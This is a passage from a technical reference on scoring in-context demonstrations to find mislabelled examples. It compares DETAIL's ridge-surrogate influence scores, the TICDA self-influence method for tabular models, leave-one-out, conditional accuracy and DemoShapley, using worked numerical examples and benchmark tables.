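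The five-demonstration example shows the benefit of a small penalty. One of the five labels is wrong, and its self-influence is 16 times that of a correct label when λ is close to zero, 9 times when λ is 1, and only 1.12 times when λ is 100. A heavy penalty pulls all the predictions towards zero, which is equally far from every label.

The example has five demonstrations and one dimension, while the real prompts in *DETAIL* have 20 demonstrations and 1,000 dimensions. With far more coefficients than demonstrations and almost no penalty, the regression can fit every label nearly perfectly, including the wrong ones, so it's not obvious why the residuals would help find them.

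They can do so because they are tiny but unequal. Let G be the 20-by-20 matrix of products mᵢ · mⱼ, and let y be the column of labels. The residuals are then exactly

r = −λ(G + λI)⁻¹y

Suppose three reviews have hidden states of length 1, the inner product of each pair is 0.9, and the labels are +1, +1 and −1. With λ at one billionth, the first two residuals are about 7 billionths in size and the third is about 13 billionths. The third is larger because the regression has to fit the opposite label to a review whose hidden state is close to those of the other two. The third review's self-influence is almost four times that of each of the others, which is enough to rank it first.

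The absolute values mean little in this situation. As Benihaddadene and colleagues point out, self-influence is accurate as an estimate of the effect of deletion only when leverages are small. Under fixed hidden states, actually deleting a demonstration and refitting the surrogate raises the loss on its own label by

Tᵢ (1 − hᵢ/2) / (1 − hᵢ)²

In the five-demonstration example, where each leverage is 1/6, this multiplies the score by 1.32, which takes the wrong label's self-influence from 0.375 to the true change of 0.495. At a leverage of 0.99 the factor is about 5,000, and small differences in leverage can then change the order of the demonstrations. The average leverage is always below the number of dimensions divided by the number of demonstrations, so it is below 0.125 for a table with 4,096 rows and 512 dimensions. For a prompt with 20 demonstrations and a penalty of one billionth,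 nearly every leverage is close to 1. The exact formula uses the same residuals and leverages as the approximate one, so a developer working with short prompts has little reason to use the approximation.

Rounding can also make H impossible to invert reliably with *DETAIL*'s setting. Neural networks usually run in single precision or less, where adding a billionth to a number near 1 leaves it unchanged, so it is safer to switch to double precision before repeating the calculation.

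### Finding the wrong labels

In the detection experiment, *DETAIL* ranked the demonstrations in 100 prompts by self-influence. Each prompt had twenty demonstrations, four of them with wrong labels, and used letters in place of the label words. The models were Vicuna-7B and Llama-2-13B. The datasets were AG News, which has four classes, and SST-2, Rotten Tomatoes and Subj, which have two.

On both models and all four datasets, self-influence found wrong labels much faster than leave-one-out scores, which did little better than checking the demonstrations at random. *DETAIL* presents these results as curves, so the advantage is hard to quantify precisely. Leave-one-out also took about ten times as long.

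Leave-one-out is easy to beat here, because a wrong label may have no effect on the one query used to compute the score. A stronger baseline would have been the probability that the model gives each label when it reaches that point in the prompt. This comes from the same run as the hidden states and requires no regression, but *DETAIL* didn't include it. The experiment therefore shows that the hidden states contain usable information about wrong labels, but it is less clear whether the surrogate is the best way to extract it.

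### Changing the demonstrations with the highest and lowest scores

Query influence is supposed to identify the demonstrations that support the right answer. *DETAIL* first tested this on a small transformer designed to match the theory of internal regression, with ten recurrent layers of 15 attention heads each. Its prompts paired images of the digits 0 and 1 with letters, and the pairing changed from prompt to prompt so that the network couldn't memorise it. In one example, the query was a 0 and the correct letter was E. The network answered wrongly after the five most influential demonstrations were removed, which left almost no zeros in the prompt, but correctly when the five least influential were removed instead, which left three. Over 1,013 prompts, accuracy also fell faster when the most influential demonstrations were removed first.

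The same pattern appeared in language models. These are the accuracies of Llama-2-13B, in percent, after *DETAIL* removed 10 of 20 demonstrations or gave 10 of them wrong labels:

| Dataset | Remove highest | Remove random | Remove lowest | Mislabel highest | Mislabel random | Mislabel lowest |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Subj | 57.0 | 57.5 | 70.0 | 38.0 | 50.0 | 63.5 |
| SST-2 | 65.5 | 74.0 | 83.0 | 22.0 | 34.5 | 41.0 |
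| Rotten Tomatoes | 63.5 | 69.0 | 79.5 | 20.5 | 31.5 | 42.0 |
| AG News | 26.0 | 50.0 | 60.0 | 17.5 | 38.5 | 56.5 |

For both Llama-2-7B and Falcon-7B, changing the highest-scoring demonstrations did the most damage on every dataset, and changing the lowest-scoring ones did the least. The overall pattern is clear, but the standard errors are between 2 and 6 points, so a few individual comparisons are uncertain, such as the one between removing random demonstrations and removing the highest-scoring ones on Subj.

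These results are less impressive than they look, because the score was computed using the test query's correct label. Demonstrations with that label tend to get high scores, as the zeros did in the digit example. On AG News, about five of the twenty demonstrations share the query's topic. Removing the ten highest-scoring demonstrations could easily remove all five, leaving the model no way to learn which letter stands for the right answer. Llama-2-7B's accuracy on AG News fell to 14.5% in this condition, well below the 25% expected from guessing. A score that only checked whether a demonstration has the same label as the query might produce much of this effect, but *DETAIL* compared its score only with random changes. A fairer test would compute influence on validation queries and measure accuracy on new ones, as *DETAIL* does when it prunes prompts.

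### Where detection failed

Mamba is a state-space model, an architecture that replaces attention with a running summary of the text so far. On Mamba-2.8B, *DETAIL*'s detection of wrong labels was close to random on SST-2 and Rotten Tomatoes. Removing demonstrations with high query influence still lowered accuracy more than removing those with low influence, but the influence scores in that test have an advantage because they are computed using the query's correct answer.

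*DETAIL* suggests that a model of this size is too small to form an internal regression, and adds that the method was never meant for state-space models. Neither explanation is fully convincing. In *Understanding In-Context Learning Beyond Transformers*, Wang, Tse and Zhu (2025) tested seven models with roughly one billion parameters, including transformers, state-space models and mixtures of the two. A Mamba model half the size of *DETAIL*'s learned from correct demonstrations on tasks such as sentiment and hate speech, and all seven models could learn consistently reversed labels from the prompt. Wang and colleagues also examined the models' internals and found that the original Mamba relied on components similar to those in transformers, while its successor, Mamba2, seemed to work differently. Small Mamba models can therefore learn from examples, but these results don't show whether they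 do it by anything like regression.

A simpler possible explanation for the failure is that Mamba stores review sentiment at a different layer or token from the one chosen. Both datasets are about film-review sentiment, so self-influence can work only if the chosen hidden states separate favourable from unfavourable reviews. A developer can check whether they do before trusting the scores. Dividing each residual by 1 − hᵢ gives the error that the surrogate would make on demonstration i after fitting only the others. If these held-out predictions match the labels no better than chance, the surrogate has learned nothing about the task, and a ranking by self-influence is worthless.

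### Ordinary labels and newer models

When the labels are ordinary words instead of *DETAIL*'s letters, a model can often do the task without any demonstrations. In Krishna Kumar's tests, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct classified film reviews with 90.4% accuracy without demonstrations, about two percentage points lower than with eight correct ones. Its answers with and without the demonstrations agreed in 89.8% of cases.

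This prior knowledge could help a score based on hidden states. If the states already separate favourable from unfavourable reviews, a few wrong labels in the prompt will not disturb them much, and those labels should be easier to find with the surrogate. But the same knowledge makes the model less likely to follow the wrong labels, so the score would work best on errors that do little damage. In *Disentangling In-Weight and In-Context Learning for Contributive Attribution*, a poster on work in progress, Trinh, Zhu and Szyller (2026) raise the related concern that scores for parts of a prompt become hard to interpret when the prompt overlaps with what the model learned in training.

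Ordinary labels also allow a much simpler detector: asking the model for its own label without showing it any demonstrations. If a model with 90.4% accuracy checked twenty reviews, four of them mislabelled, it would disagree on average with 3.6 of the wrong labels and 1.5 of the correct ones. This detector can't be used when the labels are the letters A and B, because a model that has seen no demonstrations can't know what they stand for. On an easy task with ordinary labels, a method that needs hidden states would have to outperform this detector to justify the extra work.

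Vicuna-7B and Llama-2-13B date from 2023, and nobody seems to have published a repeat of the detection test on newer language models. Xie and colleagues looked for wrong labels in prompts that used ordinary label words, and their models included Llama 3 8B, but they did not include *DETAIL* in their comparison. The method also needs access to hidden states, which companies don't provide for closed models, though *DETAIL* reports that scores from an open model can help improve prompts for GPT-3.5.

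The only existing rerun used models for tabular data. In their test on corrupted labels, Benihaddadene and colleagues measured an average AUROC over 38 datasets of 0.47 for *DETAIL* on one model and 0.37 on another, both worse than random ranking. Self-influence in the form hᵢ‖rᵢ‖² reached 0.88 and 0.89 on the same models, and shortening the hidden states from 512 numbers to 102 did not change the second figure. The test isn't a fair repeat of the original experiment, because the contexts were far longer and the penalty was 10, whereas *DETAIL* had used a billionth for this task. But within the test, *DETAIL* and self-influence fit the same kind of regression with the same penalty, so the regression alone can't explain the gap between them.

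## How the regularisation term can reverse the ranking

In their October 2026 paper, Benihaddadene and colleagues analyse how *DETAIL* differs from the self-influence score that did much better on tables. *DETAIL* adds the whole penalty on large coefficients to every demonstration's loss, while their own method, TICDA, adds none of it. This difference can move demonstrations with wrong labels from the top of the ranking to the bottom.

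### Self-influence for the rows of a table

A tabular foundation model applies in-context learning to tables. Its context is a set of rows with known labels, such as past loans marked as repaid or not, and it predicts the label of a new row without changing its parameters. One of the two models in the comparison comes from *TabICLv2* (Qu, Holzmüller and colleagues, 2026). It has about 28 million parameters and was trained entirely on about 35 million artificial tables. It compresses each row into a single vector, and in the last stage the new row's vector takes in information from the labelled rows' vectors.

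TICDA fits the ridge surrogate to the row vectors from just before this last stage. In the other model, TabDPT, it uses the vectors after layer 16 of 32. Unlike the state at the colon in *DETAIL*'s prompts, a row vector in TabICLv2 contains the row's label, because the model adds a representation of the label to every cell of a labelled row at the start. This probably makes wrong labels harder to find. Encoding each row again as an unlabelled query would avoid the problem, but that requires another run of the model, and Benihaddadene and colleagues don't do it.

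TICDA scores each demonstration by its self-influence, Tᵢ = hᵢ‖rᵢ‖², where hᵢ is the leverage and rᵢ is the residual. Slightly increasing the weight on demonstration i's squared error, while keeping the penalty fixed, moves the surrogate's prediction towards that demonstration's label at a rate of hᵢ times the residual. The demonstration's own loss, ½‖rᵢ‖², therefore falls at the rate Tᵢ.

### The extra term in *DETAIL*

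The surrogate minimises the sum of the squared-error losses ℓⱼ plus one penalty:

J(B) = Σⱼ ℓⱼ(B) + (λ/2)‖B‖²

To estimate the effect of deleting demonstration i, TICDA subtracts ℓᵢ from J, which leaves the penalty and the other demonstrations' losses unchanged. *DETAIL* instead defines the loss of demonstration i as ℓᵢ + (λ/2)‖B‖². Since J contains the penalty only once, subtracting this loss also removes the penalty, so the score estimates the joint effect of deleting the demonstration and removing the regularisation.

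The consequence is clearer in the gradients. Let aᵢ = mᵢrᵢᵀ be the gradient of the squared error alone, so that the gradient in *DETAIL* is gᵢ = aᵢ + λB. At the minimum, the slope of J is zero, so λB equals minus the sum of all the aⱼ. Substituting this cancels aᵢ:

gᵢ = −Σ_{j≠i} aⱼ

The gradient assigned to a demonstration is therefore the negative of the sum of all the other demonstrations' gradients. With 1,000 demonstrations, each assigned gradient is a sum of 999 terms, and Benihaddadene and colleagues point out that any two share 998 of them.

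The extra term seems to come from a lost factor of n. Koh and Liang fold regularisation into each example's loss, but they minimise an average over n examples, so each example carries only 1/n of the total penalty. *DETAIL* also starts by folding regularisation into each loss, and its second derivative counts the penalty once for each demonstration. The next formula counts it only once, but the gradient of each demonstration still contains all of λB.

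The self-influence score in *DETAIL* is, up to a constant factor, gᵢ multiplied by itself through H⁻¹. Expanding the product gives

Tᵢ + Xᵢ + C

The cross term Xᵢ can affect the ranking, but C can't because it is the same for every demonstration. Xᵢ is positive if giving demonstration i more weight would shrink the surrogate's coefficients, and negative if it would enlarge them.

### A case with three examples

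The following calculation is original to this reference and uses exact arithmetic. It involves three demonstrations with labels 1, 1 and −1, whose hidden states have length 1 and pairwise inner products of 0.5. The penalty λ tends to zero, similar to the value of one billionth that *DETAIL* uses to detect wrong labels.

The coefficients of a ridge regression are a weighted sum of the hidden states, B = Σⱼ αⱼmⱼ. The weights α, called dual weights, equal (G + λI)⁻¹y, where G is the matrix of inner products. Here they tend to 1.5, 1.5 and −2.5.

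Each residual is −λαᵢ, and each leverage tends to 1, so self-influence tends to λ²αᵢ². The formula printed in *DETAIL* leaves out the demonstration's own weight and tends to λ² times the sum of the other demonstrations' squared weights. The table omits the common factor λ².

| Label | Dual weight | Self-influence Tᵢ | Cross term Xᵢ | Constant C | *DETAIL*'s formula | Formula with a third of the penalty |
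| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 1.5 | 2.25 | −4.5 | 10.75 | 8.5 | 1.94 |
| 1 | 1.5 | 2.25 | −4.5 | 10.75 | 8.5 | 1.94 |
| −1 | −2.5 | 6.25 | −12.5 | 10.75 | 4.5 | 3.28 |

Self-influence ranks the example with the odd label first, but the formula as printed ranks it last. Giving each example only its one-third share of the penalty restores the original order.

The reversal doesn't depend on these particular numbers. As λ tends to zero, the two scores add up to the same constant for every demonstration, as long as no hidden state is a weighted sum of the others. Twenty states of 1,000 numbers each will normally meet this condition. One ranking is then the exact reverse of the other, and an AUROC of 0.9 for one formula means 0.1 for the other. More generally, if each demonstration carries a fraction c of the penalty, its score tends to

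c²C + (1 − 2c)Tᵢ

The ranking is correct when c is below one half and reversed when it is above. A share of 1/n therefore gives the correct ranking for any prompt with more than two demonstrations.

A larger penalty can remove the problem. In the three-example case, the printed formula ranks the odd label first once λ exceeds about 0.78. The formula also works on the earlier example with five demonstrations, one wrong label and a penalty of 1, giving the wrong label 0.67 and each correct one zero. The hidden state in that example is a single number, so the regression can't fit every label. More weight on the wrong label pulls the coefficient towards zero, which makes the cross term positive for that label. With three examples and a tiny penalty, the regression fits every label almost perfectly, and more weight on any of them makes the coefficients larger. Whether a penalty is large depends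 on the squared length of the hidden states, so a developer can't tell from λ alone which situation applies.

Query influence is much less vulnerable to this reversal. As λ shrinks, the part of the penalty term that differs between demonstrations shrinks with λ², while query influence shrinks only with λ, unless the surrogate already predicts the query almost perfectly. For example, if a query's correct label is 1 and its hidden state has an inner product of 0.5 with each of the three examples, the query influences without the penalty term are 0.28, 0.28 and −0.47, times λ. The printed formula subtracts about 0.09 from each, which leaves the order unchanged. The removal and relabelling experiments in *DETAIL* used query influence, so the reversal does not necessarily affect them.

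### An unexplained conflict

*DETAIL* nevertheless reports that its self-influence scores found wrong labels much faster than leave-one-out, in prompts with 20 demonstrations and a penalty of one billionth. In exact arithmetic, its printed formula and TICDA's can't both be good detectors in this setting. The printed formula could succeed only if the wrong labels had smaller dual weights than the correct ones, meaning that the wrong labels fitted the rest of the prompt better.

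The conflict remains unexplained. Rounding is one possible cause, because single precision can't register a gap of a few billionths between a prediction and a label of 1, so the computed scores would depend heavily on rounding errors. Or the code may differ from the printed formula, for example by leaving out λB. Running both formulas in double precision on the same prompts would quickly test these guesses.

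Anyone who implements the method from the paper can avoid a possible reversal by leaving the penalty out of each demonstration's gradient. It is also worth deliberately flipping a few labels and checking that those demonstrations rank at the top.

### Results on 38 tables

Benihaddadene and colleagues took the 38 datasets in their benchmark from TabArena, a public collection of tabular datasets. In each context, 20% of the labels were corrupted. The table gives the average AUROC for finding these labels and the rank correlation with exhaustive leave-one-out scores. DemoShapley, Xie and colleagues' method, averages a row's effect over random orders in which the rows are added. The benchmark used only eight orders.

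| Method | AUROC, TabDPT | AUROC, TabICLv2 | Correlation, TabDPT | Correlation, TabICLv2 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| TICDA self-influence | 0.88 | 0.89 | 0.79 | 0.67 |
| Leave-one-out | 0.90 | 0.80 | (reference) | (reference) |
| DemoShapley | 0.88 | 0.76 | 0.91 | 0.65 |
| *DETAIL* | 0.47 | 0.37 | −0.06 | −0.11 |

Integrated gradients had an AUROC of 0.60 on TabDPT but a correlation of only 0.20. TICDA and *DETAIL* took between 1.9 and 2.7 seconds on average, and the other methods took roughly 100 to 1,000 times as long. Leave-one-out was slightly better than TICDA at finding errors on TabDPT, so TICDA's main advantage there is speed. On TabICLv2, TICDA was faster and clearly more accurate.

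*DETAIL*'s AUROC on TabDPT is close enough to 0.5 that it could be chance. On TabICLv2 its average AUROC was 0.37, with a standard deviation of 0.17 across datasets, which puts the average more than four standard errors below 0.5. The TabICLv2 scores therefore contain some information with the wrong sign, but reversing the ranking would give an AUROC of only 0.63. The exact reversal in the three-example case doesn't apply here, because the largest contexts have eight times as many rows as a TabICLv2 vector has entries.

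The extra penalty term is the most likely cause of the gap, since it is the main difference between the formulas. The algebra shows that the term can change the ranking, but not how much it did so on these tables. Running *DETAIL* with 1/n of the penalty per row would have separated the term's effect from that of any other difference in the set-up. The benchmark contains no text prompts, so it can't settle the conflict over prompts with 20 demonstrations.

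### What stays fixed when an example is removed

Like *DETAIL*, TICDA assumes that deleting one example leaves the model's vectors for the others unchanged. Measuring the change would require running the model again for every deletion, and those runs could be used to compute leave-one-out scores directly, without a surrogate.

To check this assumption, Benihaddadene and colleagues took four large datasets and deleted 16 rows one at a time, half of them mislabelled. After each deletion they compared the new vectors from TabICLv2 with the old ones:

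| Rows in the context | Median change in the other rows' vectors |
| --- | --- |
| 512 | 2.90% |
| 1,024 | 1.73% |
| 2,048 | 0.89% |
| 4,096 | 0.48% |
| 8,192 | 0.24% |

The query vectors changed by almost exactly the same amounts. These changes shrank roughly in proportion to 1/n, which Benihaddadene and colleagues take as support for the assumption in large contexts.

The effect that the score is meant to estimate also shrinks at about that rate, because each row is a smaller part of a larger regression. This weakens the argument, since the neglected effect may stay just as large relative to the estimate, however long the context is. The paper describes how to measure this by re-encoding the context after each deletion and refitting the surrogate, but it reports only the changes in the vectors. The correlations of 0.67 and 0.79 with leave-one-out are better evidence that the approximation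 is good enough for tables.

There is less reason to trust it for a prompt with 20 demonstrations, where each one is 5% of the examples, than for a context of 4,096 rows, where each one is about 0.02%. In a language model, the error also depends on position. Deleting the last demonstration leaves the hidden states of the other 19 unchanged, while deleting the first can change all of them. Either deletion can change the query's hidden state. Scores for early demonstrations are therefore probably less reliable estimates of the effect of a deletion than scores for late ones.

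In short contexts, the vectors also have too many dimensions for the number of examples. Benihaddadene and colleagues had this problem when they used TICDA to choose which rows to label next, starting from 32 labelled rows. They randomly projected the vectors onto about one dimension for every five labelled rows. The same rule would give a prompt with 20 demonstrations four dimensions, compared with the 1,000 in *DETAIL*. The surrogate could then no longer fit every label, so its residuals would be too large to be lost in rounding, but four random dimensions might not preserve the difference between the classes. Benihaddadene and colleagues did not test this rule for finding wrong labels.

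### Rare examples with correct labels

A rare example can look suspicious even when its label is correct, because an unusual hidden state has high leverage. Suppose that the hidden states of 19 out of 20 film reviews differ along a single direction, with +1 for favourable reviews and −1 for unfavourable ones, and that 4 of the 19 have the wrong label. The remaining review is sarcastic but correctly labelled, and its hidden state has length 1 in a direction of its own. Labels are +1 or −1, and the penalty is 1. The last two columns of the table give the true rise in the surrogate's loss on a review after that review is deleted, and the size of the surrogate's error on the review when it is fitted only to the others.

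| Review | Leverage | Size of residual | Self-influence | Loss increase after deletion | Held-out error |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Sarcastic, correct label | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.125 | 0.375 | 1.00 |
| Ordinary, wrong label | 0.05 | 1.55 | 0.120 | 0.130 | 1.63 |
| Ordinary, correct label | 0.05 | 0.45 | 0.010 | 0.011 | 0.47 |

The sarcastic review ranks above all four wrong labels. Its score would be the same if its label were wrong, because no other review in the prompt supports or contradicts it. If the penalty were 0.001, the surrogate would fit the sarcastic review almost perfectly, and its self-influence would drop to about one millionth. The review would then look like the safest in the prompt, whatever its label.

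A more accurate estimate of influence makes the false flag worse. *Most Influential Subset Selection* (2024) shows that underestimating the effect of deleting high-leverage points can change the ranking of examples even in a simple linear regression. In its example, the influence function gave one point the highest score, but removing another point, which had the highest leverage, changed the prediction most. *Rescaled Influence Functions* (2025) corrects the underestimate with a separate factor for each example, and finds that the uncorrected scores can also misrank groups of examples in high-dimensional logistic regression. Such corrections help predict the effect of a deletion, but in the film-review example the corrected score for the sarcastic review is nearly three times that of a wrong label, because the surrogate does depend on that review for its direction.

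Deleting such an example can reduce accuracy on the queries that resemble it. *What Neural Networks Memorize and Why* (2020) found that image classifiers memorise outliers and mislabelled pictures, but also unusual pictures that significantly improve accuracy on similar test pictures. Most of these useful training pictures helped with only one test picture, so an average over many queries could hide their value. *Trustworthy Machine Learning via Memorization and the Granular Long-Tail* (2025), a survey, warns that existing methods sometimes filter out rare but valid examples as outliers.

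Ranking by held-out error would reduce such false flags. In the film-review example, the four wrong labels rank first with an error of 1.63, and the sarcastic review follows with 1.00. In the three-example case, the odd label has a held-out error of 1.67 and the others 1.00, even as the penalty tends to zero, so the ranking doesn't depend on differences of a few billionths. A maintainer still has to read an isolated example, or find others like it, to determine whether its label is right.

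## Scores from removing and resampling demonstrations

The surrogate scores estimate the effect of deleting a demonstration without deleting it. A developer can also change the prompt, run the model again and compare the outputs. This requires no hidden states or gradients, so it works on models available only as an online service. Some versions use the probabilities of the answers, and others need only the answers. The drawback is that the model must be run many times.

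### Errors that hide one another

For a prompt with twenty demonstrations, leave-one-out takes 21 runs per query, one with the full prompt and one for each deletion, or 2,100 runs for 100 validation queries. Leave-one-out can also miss duplicated errors, as with the copied film review.

Take an invented prompt with three demonstrations, two of which are identical copies with a flipped label. The third is correct. Suppose the model's chance of answering a query correctly depends on the prompt as follows:

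| Demonstrations in the prompt | Chance of a correct answer |
| --- | --- |
| None | 50% |
| The correct one | 90% |
| One or both flipped copies | 20% |
| The correct one and one or both flipped copies | 40% |

With all three demonstrations in place, the chance is 40%. Deleting either copy leaves it at 40%, so both copies score zero. Deleting the correct demonstration lowers it to 20%, so its score is +20 points. A developer who deletes only demonstrations with harmful scores would therefore delete nothing, although deleting both copies would raise the chance to 90%.

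Leave-one-out misses both copies because the second adds no harm to what the first does. Real errors can instead do more harm as they accumulate. In Bodner's tests on easy queries, the first of three wrong labels did little harm and the third did the most. Leave-one-out would be more likely to miss a lone error there, because the two correct examples make up for it.

Benihaddadene and colleagues removed the table rows with the worst leave-one-out scores. This worked well when 20% of the labels were wrong but not when 40% were, which is some indirect evidence of hidden errors in tables.

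### Averages over random prompts

A demonstration can't hide behind its copy in prompts that don't contain the copy. Nguyen and Wong (2023), in *In-context Example Selection with Influences*, test many random prompts and define the influence of example j as

I(j) = average accuracy of prompts with j − average accuracy of prompts without j

In the invented case, there are three possible prompts with two demonstrations. A flipped copy scores 30% − 40% = −10 points, and the correct demonstration scores 40% − 20% = +20 points. The copies no longer score zero, even though every prompt of this size contains at least one of them. Copies interfere less in a large pool because they rarely appear together. If each prompt contains four examples from a pool of 1,000, a prompt with one copy has a 0.3% chance of containing the other.

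Nguyen and Wong used pools of 400 examples and put between 10 and 52 in each prompt, depending on how many fitted. They measured each prompt's accuracy on up to 200 validation questions, and each example appeared in at least 30 prompts on average. Reaching that average requires at least 230 prompts with 52 examples each, or 1,200 with 10 each.

Chang and Jia (2022), in *Data Curation Alone Can Stabilize In-context Learning*, use an even simpler score, the average accuracy of the prompts that contain the example:

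s(i) = E[accuracy of prompt Z | i is in Z]

This conditional accuracy ranks examples in the same order as influence. Let A be the average accuracy over all prompts, K the number of examples per prompt and N the size of the pool. Example i appears in a share K/N of the prompts. If t(i) is the average accuracy without it, then A = (K/N)·s(i) + (1 − K/N)·t(i), and solving for t(i) gives

s(i) − t(i) = (N / (N − K)) · (s(i) − A)

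A, K and N are the same for every example, so ranking the examples by the difference on the left gives the same order as ranking them by s(i). In a finite sample, some examples appear more often than others, so the two rankings can differ slightly.

Both scores need many prompts, because accuracy depends heavily on which other examples are in the prompt. On film reviews, GPT-J's accuracy had a standard deviation of 11.2 points across random prompts with four examples. An average over 30 such prompts would have a standard error of about two points, which is probably larger than most examples' effects. Chang and Jia ran 100,000 prompts on this task, so each of the 1,000 examples appeared about 400 times and the standard error was closer to 0.6 points. They report that their methods need at least 10,000 prompts to work well. Their most compute-intensive experiment took more than 500 hours on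 a graphics processor.

*DETAIL* ran Nguyen and Wong's method with far fewer prompts, using 100 that each contained a single demonstration. Removing the worst-scoring half of the demonstrations gave 58.3% accuracy on Subj, compared with 65.4% for random removal, though the method beat random removal on the other three datasets. *DETAIL* also tried a regression method from Chang and Jia, which estimates a separate effect for each example at each position, but with only ten prompts. Its accuracy was close to that of random removal on all four datasets. Ten prompts can't determine the effects of twenty demonstrations at four positions, so this result is weak evidence of how well the method works with enough prompts.

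With enough prompts, the regression's predictions for new combinations of examples had correlations of 0.84 to 0.96 with the actual margins, so the effects of the examples mostly add up in prompts with three or four examples. However, Chang and Jia fitted a separate version for each pattern of labels, so the regression could account for some interactions between examples.

### Useful examples with wrong labels

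These scores measure usefulness, and a useful example can have a wrong label. Chang and Jia tested this by pairing each of 1,000 inputs with every possible label, so that most or half of the resulting examples were wrong. They then picked the 20 examples with the highest conditional accuracy, balanced across labels. The table shows how many of the 20 had the correct label:

| Task | Expected by chance | GPT-J | OPT-13B |
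| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Film-review sentiment | 10 | 20 | 19 |
| Subjective or objective | 10 | 20 | 20 |
| News topic (four classes) | 5 | 18 | 13 |
| Purpose of a citation (three classes) | 7 | 16 | 11 |
| Yes-or-no questions | 10 | 11 | 10 |

The score strongly favoured correct labels on the two easier tasks but barely favoured them on the yes-or-no questions. When Chang and Jia corrected the wrong labels among the examples selected for that task, average accuracy fell by 1.9 points on GPT-J and 0.4 points on OPT-13B. A maintainer might keep those examples to get the best prompt, but would need another way to find the errors when cleaning the pool.

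Low scores are also weak evidence of a wrong label. When every example kept its original label, GPT-J's accuracy was 60.8% with prompts made from the 20 lowest-scoring news examples, compared with 83.5% with examples from the whole pool. Wrong labels probably don't explain most of this gap. The low-scoring examples often included unusually long texts.

Nguyen and Wong looked through their lowest-scoring examples and found many that seemed mislabelled or unnatural, but they planted no errors and give no detection rate. In one example they count as mislabelled, the task is to decide whether "tea" has the same sense in "Go to the supermarket and buy some tea" and "Would you like some tea?" The label is "false", which is arguably right, since a supermarket mostly sells tea leaves and a host offers the drink. The example's influence was −0.7 points. If accuracy had a standard deviation of only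 four points between prompts, 30 appearances would give a standard error of about 0.7 points.

The scores also depend on the model. On film reviews, Chang and Jia found a correlation of 0.76 between the scores from two OPT models, but only 0.15 between those from GPT-J and OPT-13B. On Subj, the correlation between GPT-J and OPT-13B was −0.03. Whether a label is wrong doesn't depend on the model, so a low score on several unrelated models is probably better evidence of an error than a low score on one.

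### Shapley values

Leave-one-out and conditional accuracy each measure an example's effect at a single prompt size. The Shapley value, which comes from the theory of cooperative games, averages over all sizes. For a prompt with n demonstrations, it is

φᵢ = Σ_S [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] · [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

The sum runs over every set S of the other demonstrations, |S| is the size of the set, and v(S) is the model's accuracy when the prompt contains only S. *MeClear* (2026), which applies the formula to an agent's stored memories, explains the weights by counting orders. If demonstrations are added to the prompt one at a time in random order, the weight is the probability that exactly the members of S are added before i. The Shapley value is therefore the average change in accuracy when demonstration i is added.

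Here is the calculation for the invented case, in percentage points:

| Demonstrations already present | Effect of adding a flipped copy | Effect of adding the correct one |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | −30 | +40 |
| One, on average | −25 | +20 |
| Both others | 0 | +20 |
| Shapley value (average of the rows) | −18.3 | +26.7 |

The row "both others" contains the leave-one-out scores. A flipped copy does no harm there because the other copy is already in the prompt, but it does harm in the rows above, so its Shapley value is clearly negative. The three demonstrations' Shapley values add up to −10 points, the difference between the full prompt (40%) and an empty one (50%).

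Copies still dilute each other's Shapley values, because only the first copy added to the prompt does any harm. With ten flipped copies instead of two, each would score about −3 points. An exact calculation would still rank all ten below the correct demonstration, but a noisy estimate might not.

An exact calculation is rarely possible because it needs the accuracy of every subset. For twenty demonstrations, that means testing 1,048,576 prompts on every validation query. Developers instead estimate the average from a sample of random orders.

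### How DemoShapley samples

DemoShapley, the method of Xie and colleagues, estimates Shapley values for a pool of examples as follows:

1. Measure the model's accuracy on a set of development queries with only the task instructions in the prompt.
2. Draw K examples from the pool and put them in random order.
3. Append them to the prompt one at a time, measuring accuracy after each.
4. Credit each change in accuracy to the example just added, and update that example's running average.
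5. Repeat with new draws until the averages settle or the number of rounds reaches a limit.

A variant called Beta-DemoShapley gives more weight to changes measured in short prompts, where one example usually has a larger effect. In the invented case, this would make the flipped copies' scores more negative because the leave-one-out row would count for less.

A language model's output depends on the order of the demonstrations in its prompt, but the Shapley formula treats them as an unordered set. DemoShapley tries to account for order by adding examples one at a time in random orders and averaging the results. However, it scores each example when it is last in the prompt, directly before the query, so the scores don't cover cases where other examples follow it. Nguyen and Wong tried all 24 orders of four-example prompts on OPT-6.7B and found that the average size of an example's influence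 was about two points larger in the last position than in the first. *PIAST* (2025), which uses Shapley values to decide whether to replace, drop or keep the least helpful example, tests every subset in the prompt's existing order. This seems more suitable than random orders for a prompt whose order is already fixed.

DemoShapley's printed algorithm also leaves any change in accuracy below a threshold out of the average, instead of counting it as zero. An example that lowers accuracy by ten points in one round and has no effect in nine others would get a score of −10, though its average over all ten rounds is −1. An implementation should probably count the small changes too.

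### Ten flipped labels among a hundred

Besides toxic text, Xie and colleagues tested the scores on census data, where the model had to predict a person's income level. The table gives the average rank of the ten flipped examples in each pool of 100, where rank 1 is the most suspicious. The number in brackets is how many flipped examples ranked in the top ten.

| Method | Toxic text, GPT-3.5 | Census, GPT-3.5 | Toxic text, GPT-J | Census, GPT-J |
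| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DemoShapley | 22.3 (3) | 24.2 (2) | 35.4 (3) | 32.4 (4) |
| Beta-DemoShapley | 23.3 (4) | 28.5 (2) | 24.1 (3) | 38.0 (2) |
| Conditional accuracy | 25.9 (2) | 22.2 (2) | 47.2 (1) | 30.2 (3) |
| Influence | 25.9 (2) | 22.2 (2) | 45.3 (1) | 31.5 (3) |
| Leave-one-out | 29.1 (3) | 30.8 (2) | 38.7 (2) | 39.9 (1) |

A random order would give the flipped examples an average rank of 50.5 and put one of them in the top ten. The two DemoShapley variants did better in every test, with average ranks between 22.3 and 38.0, which correspond to AUROCs between 0.81 and 0.64. They still left at least six of the ten flipped examples outside the top ten.

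The average rank of ten examples in a random order has a standard deviation of almost nine, which is larger than most of the gaps between methods. A random order would put two or more errors in the top ten about a quarter of the time. Conditional accuracy and influence would rank examples identically if every example appeared equally often, so the small differences between them on GPT-J show the effect of uneven sampling.

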